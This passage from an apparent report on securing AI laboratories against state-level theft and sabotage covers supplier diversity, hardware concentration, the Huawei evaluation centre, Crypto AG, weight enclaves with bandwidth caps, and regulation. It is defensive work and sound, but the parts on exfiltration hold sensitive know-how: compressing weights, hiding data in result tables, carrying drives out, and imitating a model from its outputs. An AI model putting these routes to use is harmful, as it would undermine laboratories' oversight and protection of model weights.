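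If both compartments hold copies of the same secret, separating their supply chains raises the expected cost from 0.2 to 0.36, because the thief needs only one copy and *L* is therefore 1. A laboratory could easily make this mistake with weights, since the SL5 draft allows several isolated networks at different sites, and each may hold a copy of the same model. Using a different supplier at each site would give a thief more ways to steal it. To prevent theft, every site should use the supply chain that the laboratory trusts most.

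The risk of sabotage or stoppages can reverse this advice. If an attacker corrupts the calculations at one site, engineers can detect this by repeating an experiment on another company's hardware. If one supplier stops delivering, the other site can keep working. A laboratory may reasonably accept a higher risk of theft for these benefits, but it should do so knowingly.

### Whether separate suppliers fail separately

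The 4 percent figure assumes that compromising one supplier makes it no easier to compromise the other. A 1986 experiment tested a similar assumption about software. Some engineers had proposed that separate teams each write a version of a critical program, with a majority vote deciding the output. They expected the versions to fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and calculated whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it went through a million random tests.

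Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. One program written in Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program written in California failed all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of tests that both failed would have been 0.3.

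The most likely explanation is that the students found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked only one of the two possible arrangements. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small application and that several versions may still be more reliable than one. But random tests may understate how serious the overlap is for security, because an attacker can search for an input that defeats two products, even one that might almost never occur by accident, and use it repeatedly.

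Interest in writing several versions of a program is growing again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A laboratory could have a model write a second version of a small critical component. If the same model writes both versions, they may well share its mistakes.

Evidence from real products is more encouraging. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 18 years of entries in a US government database of security flaws. It found 2,270 valid flaws in 11 server operating systems and counted how many each pair shared. The table shows some of the pairs.

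| Pair | Flaws in each | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 |
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2008 | 495 and 334 | 80 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 |

Shared code mattered more than who supplied the system. Debian and Red Hat come from separate organisations, but both are versions of Linux, and 31 percent of Debian's flaws also affected Red Hat. Systems from different families shared few flaws or none. When the researchers left out applications and counted only flaws that attackers could exploit remotely, the number shared by Debian and Red Hat fell from 66 to 13. Removing unnecessary software from both compartments should therefore make each one safer and leave them with fewer flaws in common.

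The data end in 2011 and include only published flaws. Garcia and colleagues also assumed that one attack would work on every system with a shared flaw, which may overstate the danger. Their main finding still fits recent cases, such as the UEFI flaw found in 2026, which was in code that three competing firmware companies all used.

Neither study covers deliberate tampering. A spy who plants a backdoor at one company does not automatically get into another, so backdoors may overlap less than accidental flaws do. But a government with legal power over both companies could order each of them to help. The laboratory should therefore compare the results of the ownership checks on both suppliers.

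### How few companies make the hardware

A laboratory can choose between accelerators from several designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, but it has less choice further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC earned 72.5 percent of foundry revenue (income from making chips that other companies design) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung earned 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher.

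TrendForce also reports that demand for AI processors filled TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production lines. This demand came from both graphics processors, the kind of accelerator NVIDIA sells, and custom chips. Two compartments that use different brands of accelerator may therefore depend on the same factories.

Intel and Samsung also run advanced chip factories. Both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those were processors for laptops and phones. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that Samsung has also won orders for AI accelerators, including NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU. If one compartment used that chip and the other used NVIDIA's graphics processors, they might avoid sharing a factory but would still both depend on NVIDIA. The Groq chip is also designed for running models rather than training them.

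Leading accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the rounded revenue shares for the second quarter as 50 percent for SK hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein used export statistics to estimate third-quarter sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

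If each compartment's memory came from a maker picked at random in proportion to the second-quarter shares, the two compartments would have the same maker about 38 percent of the time. The laboratory can ask which company made the memory in each batch, though it may not be able to choose the maker.

No laboratory can buy two fully independent supply chains for advanced hardware, but a chip factory is one of the harder places to attack. In the example laboratory, the training methods and data selection teams both depend on the cloud provider behind the laboratory's code-hosting, chat and log-in services. This shared dependency is easier to address. Moving the training methods team's work off those services would separate the two teams more than finding a second chip factory would, and would cost far less.

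### Separate channels, hidden buyers and random choice

Buying different brands offers little protection if the same buyer, warehouse and technician handle them all. Each compartment can have its own authorised buyer, reseller, carrier, storeroom and internal package server. If compartments share a package server, a malicious package that gets past its reviewers will reach everyone. If one compartment installs ordinary updates a week after the other, it may escape an attack that someone discovers during that week.

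The laboratory can also hide which deliveries belong to it. An internal NSA document quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) shows that the agency knew which organisation had ordered the equipment it altered on its way to Syria. Cisco shipped equipment to addresses unconnected to the customer to deny interceptors that information.

John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, explained in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that an agency that didn't know where a router was going would "have to target all of them". Some customers drove to a distributor to collect their equipment. Stewart acknowledged that some risk would always remain. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* also reports his point that Cisco loses control of a package once it hands it to a courier.

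A decoy address works better for a few routers than for thousands of accelerators, because few organisations have the electricity to run that many accelerators and an attacker could guess which one bought them. It also doesn't hide the buyer from an attacker who can read the seller's order records. If export rules require the seller to know the real customer, the seller can share the name only with the staff who make the legal checks and leave it off labels and shipping documents. The laboratory should arrange updates and repairs under the same neutral name, or the first support request will reveal who owns the equipment. It should also vet any company that receives goods on its behalf, as it would any other supplier.

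Buying from existing stock makes targeting harder still. Suppose a distributor has 500 identical network switches and the laboratory picks ten at random. An attacker who has altered five of them has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one into the laboratory (1 − 0.98⁵). For an even chance, the attacker would have to alter about 34. An attacker who intercepts a shipment of ten labelled for the laboratory needs to alter only one. The laboratory should choose the units itself and take them away immediately, so that nobody can replace them afterwards.

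This method suits switches, laptops and spare drives. Accelerators are so scarce that a distributor is unlikely to have hundreds available, so the laboratory has to rely on a lottery after delivery for those.

Repairs can undo this separation. A technician who works in both compartments could install an altered part in each, or carry malicious software between them on a diagnostic laptop. Each compartment therefore needs its own technicians, tools and stock of inspected spares. If an outside firm does the repairs, none of its staff should be approved to work in both compartments.

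### What separation costs

Suppose the example laboratory buys the 400 accelerators for its training methods compartment from a second maker at about $40,000 each, or $16 million in all. The invented figures below show where the extra money might go in the first year.

| Item | Assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 15 percent more for a small order | $2.4 million |
| Software | Eight engineers for a year, at $500,000 each | $4 million |
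| Repairs | Three more technicians, at $200,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $7 million |

Adapting the software is the largest item because engineers tune training code closely to one maker's chips. Even after they adapt it, small differences in arithmetic can make the same experiment give slightly different results in the two compartments. The three technicians would work only during the day. Round-the-clock cover would need at least five people, but 400 accelerators would produce only about 20 failures a year at the earlier failure rate, so it would be cheaper to leave a faulty machine off overnight.

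Suppose losing one compartment would cost $100 million and each chain has a 20 percent chance of being compromised that year. On average, separation then saves 16 percent of the amount by which the cost of losing both exceeds $200 million, so losing both would have to cost at least $244 million to justify spending $7 million. If the chance of compromise were 2 percent, the threshold would be about $557 million. The laboratory can't know these figures precisely, but the calculation shows that separation is hard to justify unless the two compartments are worth much more to a thief together than separately.

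The second supplier may also be less secure than the laboratory's first choice. If its chain has a 30 percent chance of compromise instead of 20, separation helps only if losing both compartments is at least 2.7 times as bad as losing one. Separation also adds vetting work. At 27 days for each critical supplier, vetting a second supplier for all seven would take 189 days of staff time. The NIST control on diversity that Thiergart and colleagues adopt comes with a warning that the added complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

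Current memory shortages make it harder to split an order. Counterpoint, a market research firm, says memory customers now compete to secure supplies rather than to negotiate prices (凤凰网, *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). It expects most major new factories to start production only in 2028. TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for memory, including high-bandwidth memory, will rise 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026 (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). Long-term contracts with price limits cover about half of all purchases. An AI server maker with such a contract can probably offer better prices and delivery dates than a smaller rival without one.

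A laboratory that wants a second hardware supplier should begin long before it needs the machines. It can first order a few dozen accelerators, adapt some of its software to them and estimate how much work the rest would take.

### When only one maker will serve

Sometimes only one manufacturer's accelerators are good enough, or only one manufacturer will deliver on time. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers only "where feasible", and they ask for other protections where the market offers too little choice.

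Several companies build servers around the same accelerator, so the laboratory can still use a different server maker for each compartment, with different management controllers and network cards. It should also check that the firmware differs. This would confine an attack on one assembly line or one maker's update service to a single compartment, but it would not confine a backdoor in the accelerator itself.

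Buying different generations of the same accelerator gives weaker separation because they are likely to share flaws. In the Windows figures, 84 percent of the flaws in Windows 2008 also affected its predecessor, Windows 2003, while only 24 percent affected Windows 2000. These figures are for operating systems, but chip makers reuse designs and firmware in much the same way. Choosing generations further apart might reduce the overlap, though the older chips would be slower and might lack important security features.

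The laboratory may be able to write its own versions of smaller components instead of using a second supplier. Thiergart and colleagues want it to keep the source code, build scripts and tests for such components so that it can maintain them. An in-house version could work for a job scheduler or a file-transfer program, but no laboratory can quickly build a replacement for a leading accelerator.

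When a laboratory cannot replace a product, the most useful protection is often to place another company's product in series with it. For example, an unrelated supplier could provide the device that limits how much data can leave a cluster. An implant in an accelerator could then collect the weights but would struggle to send them out unless the attacker had also compromised that device. A training recipe is small enough to fit within the limit, so people would still have to review what leaves the most sensitive compartment.

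## How much confidence is possible against a state

Clean results on all these checks, from ownership searches to matching hashes, are good evidence that a critical supplier is free of carelessness and ordinary crime. They are much weaker evidence that a state has not interfered, because a state can study the checks in advance and rework its attack until it passes them.

### What a passed test is worth

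Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a supplier is compromised, and the laboratory has a test that catches 20 percent of such compromises and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 suppliers like this one, 100 would be compromised. The test would catch 20 of them and pass the other 980, including 80 compromised ones. The chance that a supplier is compromised after passing is therefore:

80 / 980 = 8.2 percent

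The test has hardly changed the laboratory's risk. A better test would help more, but a pass would still mean little unless the test were very good.

| Share of compromises the test catches | Chance of compromise after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If each of the example laboratory's seven critical suppliers starts with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one is compromised is 52 percent. After all seven pass the 20 percent test, it is still 45 percent. Repeating the test would not lower the risk further if it looks for the same signs. Passing three different tests that each catch 20 percent of what the others miss would lower one supplier's risk to 5.4 percent.

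Nobody knows how often a test catches a state's best work. Engineers measure tests against tampering that a colleague planted or that has become public, which excludes a state's unpublished methods. A test can therefore have a good record and still be useless against the attacker the laboratory fears most. Suppose the 10 percent risk consists of an 8 percent chance of compromise by criminals and a 2 percent chance of compromise by a state, and the test catches 60 percent of the criminals' work but only 2 percent of the state's. A pass lowers the total risk to about 5.4 percent, but the chance of a state compromise rises slightly, to 2.06 percent, because the test rules out much of the criminals' work and almost none of the state's.

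The tests are still worth running because a failure is conclusive if there are no false alarms. There are also far more criminals than spies, and a state that has to defeat the tests must use methods it would rather save. But a laboratory should not treat a long list of passes as evidence that no state has got in.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Few customers have examined a supplier as closely as Britain examined Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the company and the British government. Its staff could read Huawei's source code and test Huawei's products on replicas of customers' networks. They reported their findings to the network operators and the government's cyber security agency, now called the National Cyber Security Centre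 (NCSC).

Huawei owned the centre, which was a conflict of interest. To offset it, all permanent staff had to pass the same vetting as members of the British intelligence services. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. Huawei's ownership does not seem to have softened the centre's findings, since they were very damaging to the company.

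In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. By 2018 it would give only "limited assurance". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeats that judgement and explains the reasons for it.

The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018. That year it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach over the public network. Some flaws from earlier versions remained in newer ones.

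The more basic problem was that the centre could not show it was reading the right code. British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If the source code in Banbury did not produce those binaries, even a perfect review would not have covered the software the networks were running. The centre therefore tried to compile each product itself and compare the result with Huawei's release. The two had to be equivalent, but not identical as a fully reproducible build would require.

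Only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, had a repeatable build by the time of the 2018 report. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks could not provide. Huawei delivered further pilot products, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year. When it investigated the delay, it found several causes in the way Huawei built its software:

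- The virtual machines (simulated computers) used for builds contained old source code and leftovers from earlier builds.
- Huawei kept poor track of which code, tools and scripts went into each product.
- Some build tools were out of support, and some could give different results from the same input.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

The centre and the NCSC concluded that it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch than to keep trying to match its output. The HCSEC Oversight Board points out that even a successful match, which links source to binary, would not show whether the code is secure, and Thompson's compiler attack shows how a backdoor could go undetected in the comparison.

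The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. This is only modestly reassuring, because many kinds of attacker could exploit them. A state has little need to plant a backdoor in a product with hundreds of ordinary flaws, and it could disguise any backdoor it did plant as another mistake.

Huawei did improve in some respects. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), it provided eight builds during 2020 that the centre could link to their source code, and it fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported. It also promised equivalence between source code and build for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

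In May 2020 the United States tightened its limits on Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some Huawei products and advised operators to stop buying them. Years of checking a supplier can lose much of their value when that supplier has to change its own suppliers.

An AI laboratory would struggle to match even this limited result. Thirty-eight people working for a year provide roughly 300 times the 27 days that the example laboratory sets aside for vetting a critical supplier, and few suppliers would give it their source code, let alone their chip designs. The laboratory can more easily copy one rule. After a contractual matter restricted which products the NCSC could examine, the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the agency must be able to choose freely. A laboratory that negotiates a right to inspect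 should likewise make sure that the supplier cannot choose what the laboratory sees.

### Crypto AG

Britain doubted Huawei from the start, but Crypto AG's customers trusted it with their most secret messages, and some kept doing so for almost half a century after two intelligence services bought it.

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, opened the company in Switzerland in 1952. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how he had already begun talks with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, who wanted him to sell most countries only machines whose messages the United States could read. They reached an understanding but never put it in writing. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became equal owners of the company. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

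*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based partly on the CIA's internal history, reports that Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries. American and German intelligence agencies influenced whom the company hired, how it designed its machines and where it tried to sell them. They also weakened the encryption so that they could break it. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The agencies spent the profits from sales on other operations. The CIA remained involved until 2018, when it sold the company's assets.

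The ownership checks described earlier would have failed to show who owned Crypto AG. When Hagelin founded the company, he used a common way of avoiding tax that also hid its ownership. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, whose legal owner was an entity set up by a local law firm. Real control came from bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificates, and these had passed to Hagelin's private foundation. Anyone who traced the ownership would have reached a law firm that did not discuss its clients. Even after the company's liquidation in 2018, Liechtenstein law kept the shareholders' identities secret.

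In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that the company's equipment was rigged. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings, records that federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who did since autumn 1993 but did not tell the country's political leaders. It used this knowledge to read other countries' messages. Within the service, only its successive heads and at most two other employees knew.

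The Soviet Union and China escaped because they suspected the company's Western ties and never bought its machines. Refusing to buy on suspicion alone is sensible for a customer with alternatives, but a laboratory that did the same might have no supplier left for accelerators.

The other group was the Swiss authorities. The committee concluded that they had never received weakened devices from Crypto AG, and gave much of the credit to their ability to inspect the machines and influence their design. It thought they could do this only with suppliers that develop and make their products in Switzerland. But buying from a domestic company was not enough. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, the authorities discovered that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large corporations. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the manufacturer as Omnisec.

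Crypto AG gave different customers different levels of security, and according to a fact sheet that the committee saw in 2007, many makers of encryption devices did the same. A supplier may deceive only a few of its customers, so a laboratory should be careful about relying on other customers' good experience or on a test of a unit that the supplier chose.

This evidence is unusually strong for a story about espionage. The Swiss committee confirmed that the CIA history was genuine, although it found small errors about Switzerland in it. However, the CIA itself called the operation the intelligence coup of the century, and an agency's history of its own operation may overstate its success.

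### The dispute over whether the highest level is possible

Some security practitioners think no measures a laboratory would realistically adopt could stop a state's top-priority operation. A valuable model has to stay for years on working machines that people maintain, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Complete isolation and a fully controlled supply chain might help, but they expect laboratories to reject these as too disruptive, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They would rather put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft.

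The history of defence contracting gives them some support. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey recalls how Chinese attackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and had every reason to protect it. But many companies worked on the project, and the attackers started with the less secure ones, then used that access to reach others.

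RAND claims only that the highest level could plausibly stop most such operations, and the SL5 Task Force's wording is similar. If a laboratory had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of three independent operations, it would have only a 51 percent chance of stopping all three (0.8³). The two sides disagree less about what is technically possible than about what laboratories will accept. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same pattern among their experts, who disagreed about strict measures without generally denying either the need for them or their cost.

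Jeffrey, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, takes a middle position. Jeffrey thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target, but doing so is expensive, so they have to choose which ones to attack. Protecting weights would require no new science, in Jeffrey's view, but might take five years of development and, Jeffrey guesses, about a third of an AI company's budget. If that guess is even roughly right, a company would fall behind if it paid for this protection and its competitors did not.

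RAND's experts also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding that blocks readable radio signals from computers. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. Each group probably judged by the attacks it knows. Most companies suffer attacks over the internet, while intelligence officers have seen operations that never became public.

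For hardware from untrusted suppliers, the intelligence experts have the better case, because isolating a network does not stop an implant that has its own radio. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks around machines that process the most sensitive models. The shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. But an attacker will not pay for a radio implant while there is an easier way in, so a laboratory that still lets suppliers log in remotely with a password should fix that first.

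### Designing systems so that suppliers need less trust

If a laboratory cannot establish that its suppliers are honest, it can try to arrange its systems so that a dishonest supplier can achieve little. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued that the AI industry does not have time to move its supply chain to the United States and will need other controls to compensate.

The SL5 draft relies mainly on isolation. The laboratory's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. A hardware device at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave. Even if an attacker controls every accelerator inside and nobody notices, the weights can't leave over the network faster than the cap allows.

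The earlier figure of 185 days for stealing two terabytes of weights was based on a link of one megabit per second. The table shows how long theft would take with different bandwidth caps and kinds of data, if the attacker could use the whole link. In the table, "insight" means a 10-kilobyte description of a training method.

| Cap on outgoing data | Weights (2 terabytes) | Training code (2 megabytes) | Insight (10 kilobytes) |
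|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 16 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 3 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 27 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 100 bits per second | 5,000 years | 44 hours | 13 minutes |

The protection for weights is somewhat weaker than the table suggests, because a thief could store each number less precisely and shrink the file to a quarter of its size, cutting the transfer time from 185 days to 46. But legitimate traffic needs most of the link, and a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part of it. At a tenth of the capacity, the smaller file would take 463 days.

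The cap also works only if the laboratory can operate within it. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This may stop being true once AI systems do most of the research. If models inside the enclave wrote a million tokens a second for use outside, at about four bytes each, the link would have to carry 32 megabits per second. At that rate the weights could leave in less than six days. The draft therefore suggests processing results inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only what people need. For example, the most capable model might write an experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

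Training one model across several sites also becomes difficult, because the draft does not allow direct network links between enclaves and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft leaves open whether such training is practical. Drives also create a way around the cap, since two terabytes fit on a memory card that a bribed technician could carry out in a pocket. The cap limits only network transfers, so the laboratory also has to search people and control every storage device.

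The device that enforces the cap also comes from a supplier. It is much simpler than an accelerator, and the laboratory can check its main function by trying to push more data through it than the cap allows. A hidden command could still switch the limit off, so it is safer to put two devices from unrelated makers in series. The laboratory still has to trust these makers, but it then depends on a few simple products instead of thousands of complicated ones.

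### Why insights and experiments remain exposed

A cap on outgoing data that is loose enough for useful work cannot protect a short insight. At 100 bits per second, about one megabyte can leave each day, or roughly 180,000 words, which would take a reviewer about 15 hours to read. The training recipe could leave in 13 minutes at that rate. A laboratory can have people approve everything that leaves, but malicious software could hide a recipe in the last digits of a table of results, where a reviewer would see only ordinary numbers. Under the draft, laboratories should look for such hidden messages, though it offers no guarantee that they will find them.

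Model outputs fall somewhere between weights and insights. A cap of one megabit per second limits how much text a thief can take, but a full day at that rate would still carry about 2.7 billion tokens. The thief could use them to train an imitation of the model without taking the weights.

Researchers also carry insights in their heads when they leave work, so RAND's highest security level for insights includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. If a laboratory isolates its machines, a state may give up on its hardware suppliers and try to recruit its staff instead.

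Limits on outgoing data do not prevent sabotage either, because a saboteur does not need to send anything out. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. An altered accelerator in a weight enclave could spoil a calculation without contacting anyone. Thiergart thinks states will have more reason to sabotage one another's projects as AI takes over AI research, because a project delayed by weeks might lose its lead for good. If so, the best available design protects against weight theft but not against sabotage, which may become the more serious threat.

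A laboratory can detect such sabotage by repeating part of the work on another maker's hardware. If an attacker corrupts 50 of the 100,000 steps in a training run, a random sample of 1 percent of the steps has about a 39 percent chance of including at least one corrupted step, and a 5 percent sample has about a 92 percent chance. The corruption must also be larger than the normal small differences between the two kinds of chip. A careful attacker would try to keep it below that level, although smaller errors may also do less harm.

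### How secure laboratories are now

Public estimates put the leading laboratories well below the level needed against a state. In February 2024 Jeffrey guessed most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. In 2026 the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart helps to lead, still placed the best current practice below SL5.

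These are informed guesses by people who know the industry, none of whom cites an inspection. The guesses are too rough to show how much laboratories improved between the two talks. Both speakers want laboratories to spend more on security, which might make them pessimistic. But Jeffrey notes that victims never detect most state attacks, so a laboratory's lack of known attacks would not be good evidence that the estimates are too pessimistic.

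Laboratories have promised less than the term "frontier security" might suggest. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 set a security standard for the company's most capable models at the time. The standard explicitly did not cover state programmes specifically targeting the company, including those that worked through insiders. This exclusion would also apply to a supplier's employee whom such a programme had recruited. Laboratories revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check which attackers the current version excludes and whether it counts the staff of cloud providers and other suppliers as insiders.

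At SL2 or SL3, a state could usually get in by stealing a contractor's password or bribing an employee, which would cost much less than corrupting a chip factory or buying a supplier. Most laboratories would therefore reduce the risk from states more by closing old accounts, limiting contractors' access and controlling software packages than by searching for hidden circuits. These measures would not stop a top-priority operation, but they would force a state to use one of its few such operations to get in.

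## What governments require and what only they can provide

A laboratory at SL2 or SL3 can make most of its next improvements without help. Above SL3, it begins to need things only a state has, such as knowledge of which companies a foreign intelligence service secretly owns. Governments can also require laboratories to check their suppliers, but so far they have required very little.

### Rules that bind laboratories or their suppliers

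| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks about suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Secretary of Defense now, and later companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | A framework that covers counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering | Law since December 2025, but contractors have no duties until the department writes the framework into its contract rules |
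| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Nothing specific | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; the code covers only companies that sign it | Checks on some contractors and on training data | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
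| US rule on parts from listed companies | Companies seeking approval for new electronic devices | No data-processing hardware from those companies | In force since 8 September 2026 |
| US listing of foreign-made power inverters | Companies seeking approval for new models | No new foreign-made models without an exemption | In force since 28 July 2026 |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closest to a security standard for AI suppliers. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. They apply to AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires, along with their weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop them. A laboratory that sold the department a model might therefore have to protect the training methods behind it, but the law would not cover a stronger model that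 the laboratory kept for its own research.

The law sets no date for the framework. The law's only deadline, in June 2026, was for a status report to Congress. Elevate Consult's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, describes the framework as still in development after that date. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must build the framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing programme for checking contractors' security. The department suspended the next phase of CMMC in July, so the framework has to extend a programme that is being redesigned.

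SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow it. The law doesn't mention algorithmic insights, and it leaves each developer to decide how far to check suppliers. Developers must report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. If a cloud provider's employee copied a model for a foreign government and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the developer to report the theft.

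The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. That infrastructure often belongs to a supplier, so the model's provider has to secure it through contracts. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show compliance. Signatories check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, look for tampering in training data, and report serious security breaches within five days. Their security goal must cover insiders and non-state attackers. The code leaves more room for judgement about state attackers, and a signatory could comply while aiming below SL4.

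### Restrictions on foreign-made equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for the American market, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security. Listed companies such as Huawei already could not get new devices approved, but other manufacturers could still use their parts. The FCC (2026) announced in July that it would no longer approve new devices containing "smart" components from these companies.

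*FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, says the ban covers chips and modules that process digital data. It does not cover software or firmware, so an approved device could still run firmware that a listed company wrote. The firm describes the rule as applying to wireless equipment, so a laboratory should ask its suppliers whether a particular server or switch is covered.

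The FCC has also proposed that applicants submit hardware and software bills of materials listing who made each component and where. If manufacturers shared these with customers, a laboratory would no longer have to press each server maker for a list.

The inverter listing covers foreign-made inverters as a category, so one from an allied country needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does. Inverters convert between direct and alternating current, and data centres use them with batteries and solar panels. The law firm Steptoe points out that the Covered List used to focus on individual companies and now includes whole categories of foreign-made equipment. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes possible exemptions for models approved before 28 July and for those with conditional approval from the defence or homeland security departments.

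A ban on Chinese optical transceivers would affect AI clusters more. These small modules turn electrical signals into light, and a large cluster needs many thousands of them. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that the FCC was drafting a ban on new models to prevent data theft, malware and disruption. Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026) reported in September that the FCC's final equipment rules had left transceivers out, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* reported on 10 November that the FCC was still considering a ban.

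Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, according to Counterpoint figures that Kwon cites. If the example laboratory's cluster used four for each accelerator, it would need 80,000, and about 53,000 of those would come from Chinese companies if its purchases matched the market. A laboratory planning a new cluster should find out now whether non-Chinese makers could supply it.

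Such bans remove some suppliers that a hostile state could direct openly, but they don't protect against a front company registered in a permitted country or an honest American supplier that attackers have broken into, as happened with SolarWinds.

### Guidance that laboratories can choose to follow

In March 2026 eight countries' security agencies published joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists partner agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, where the NSA issued the document. The guidance revises and expands an earlier publication, so a contract that refers to it should give its publication date.

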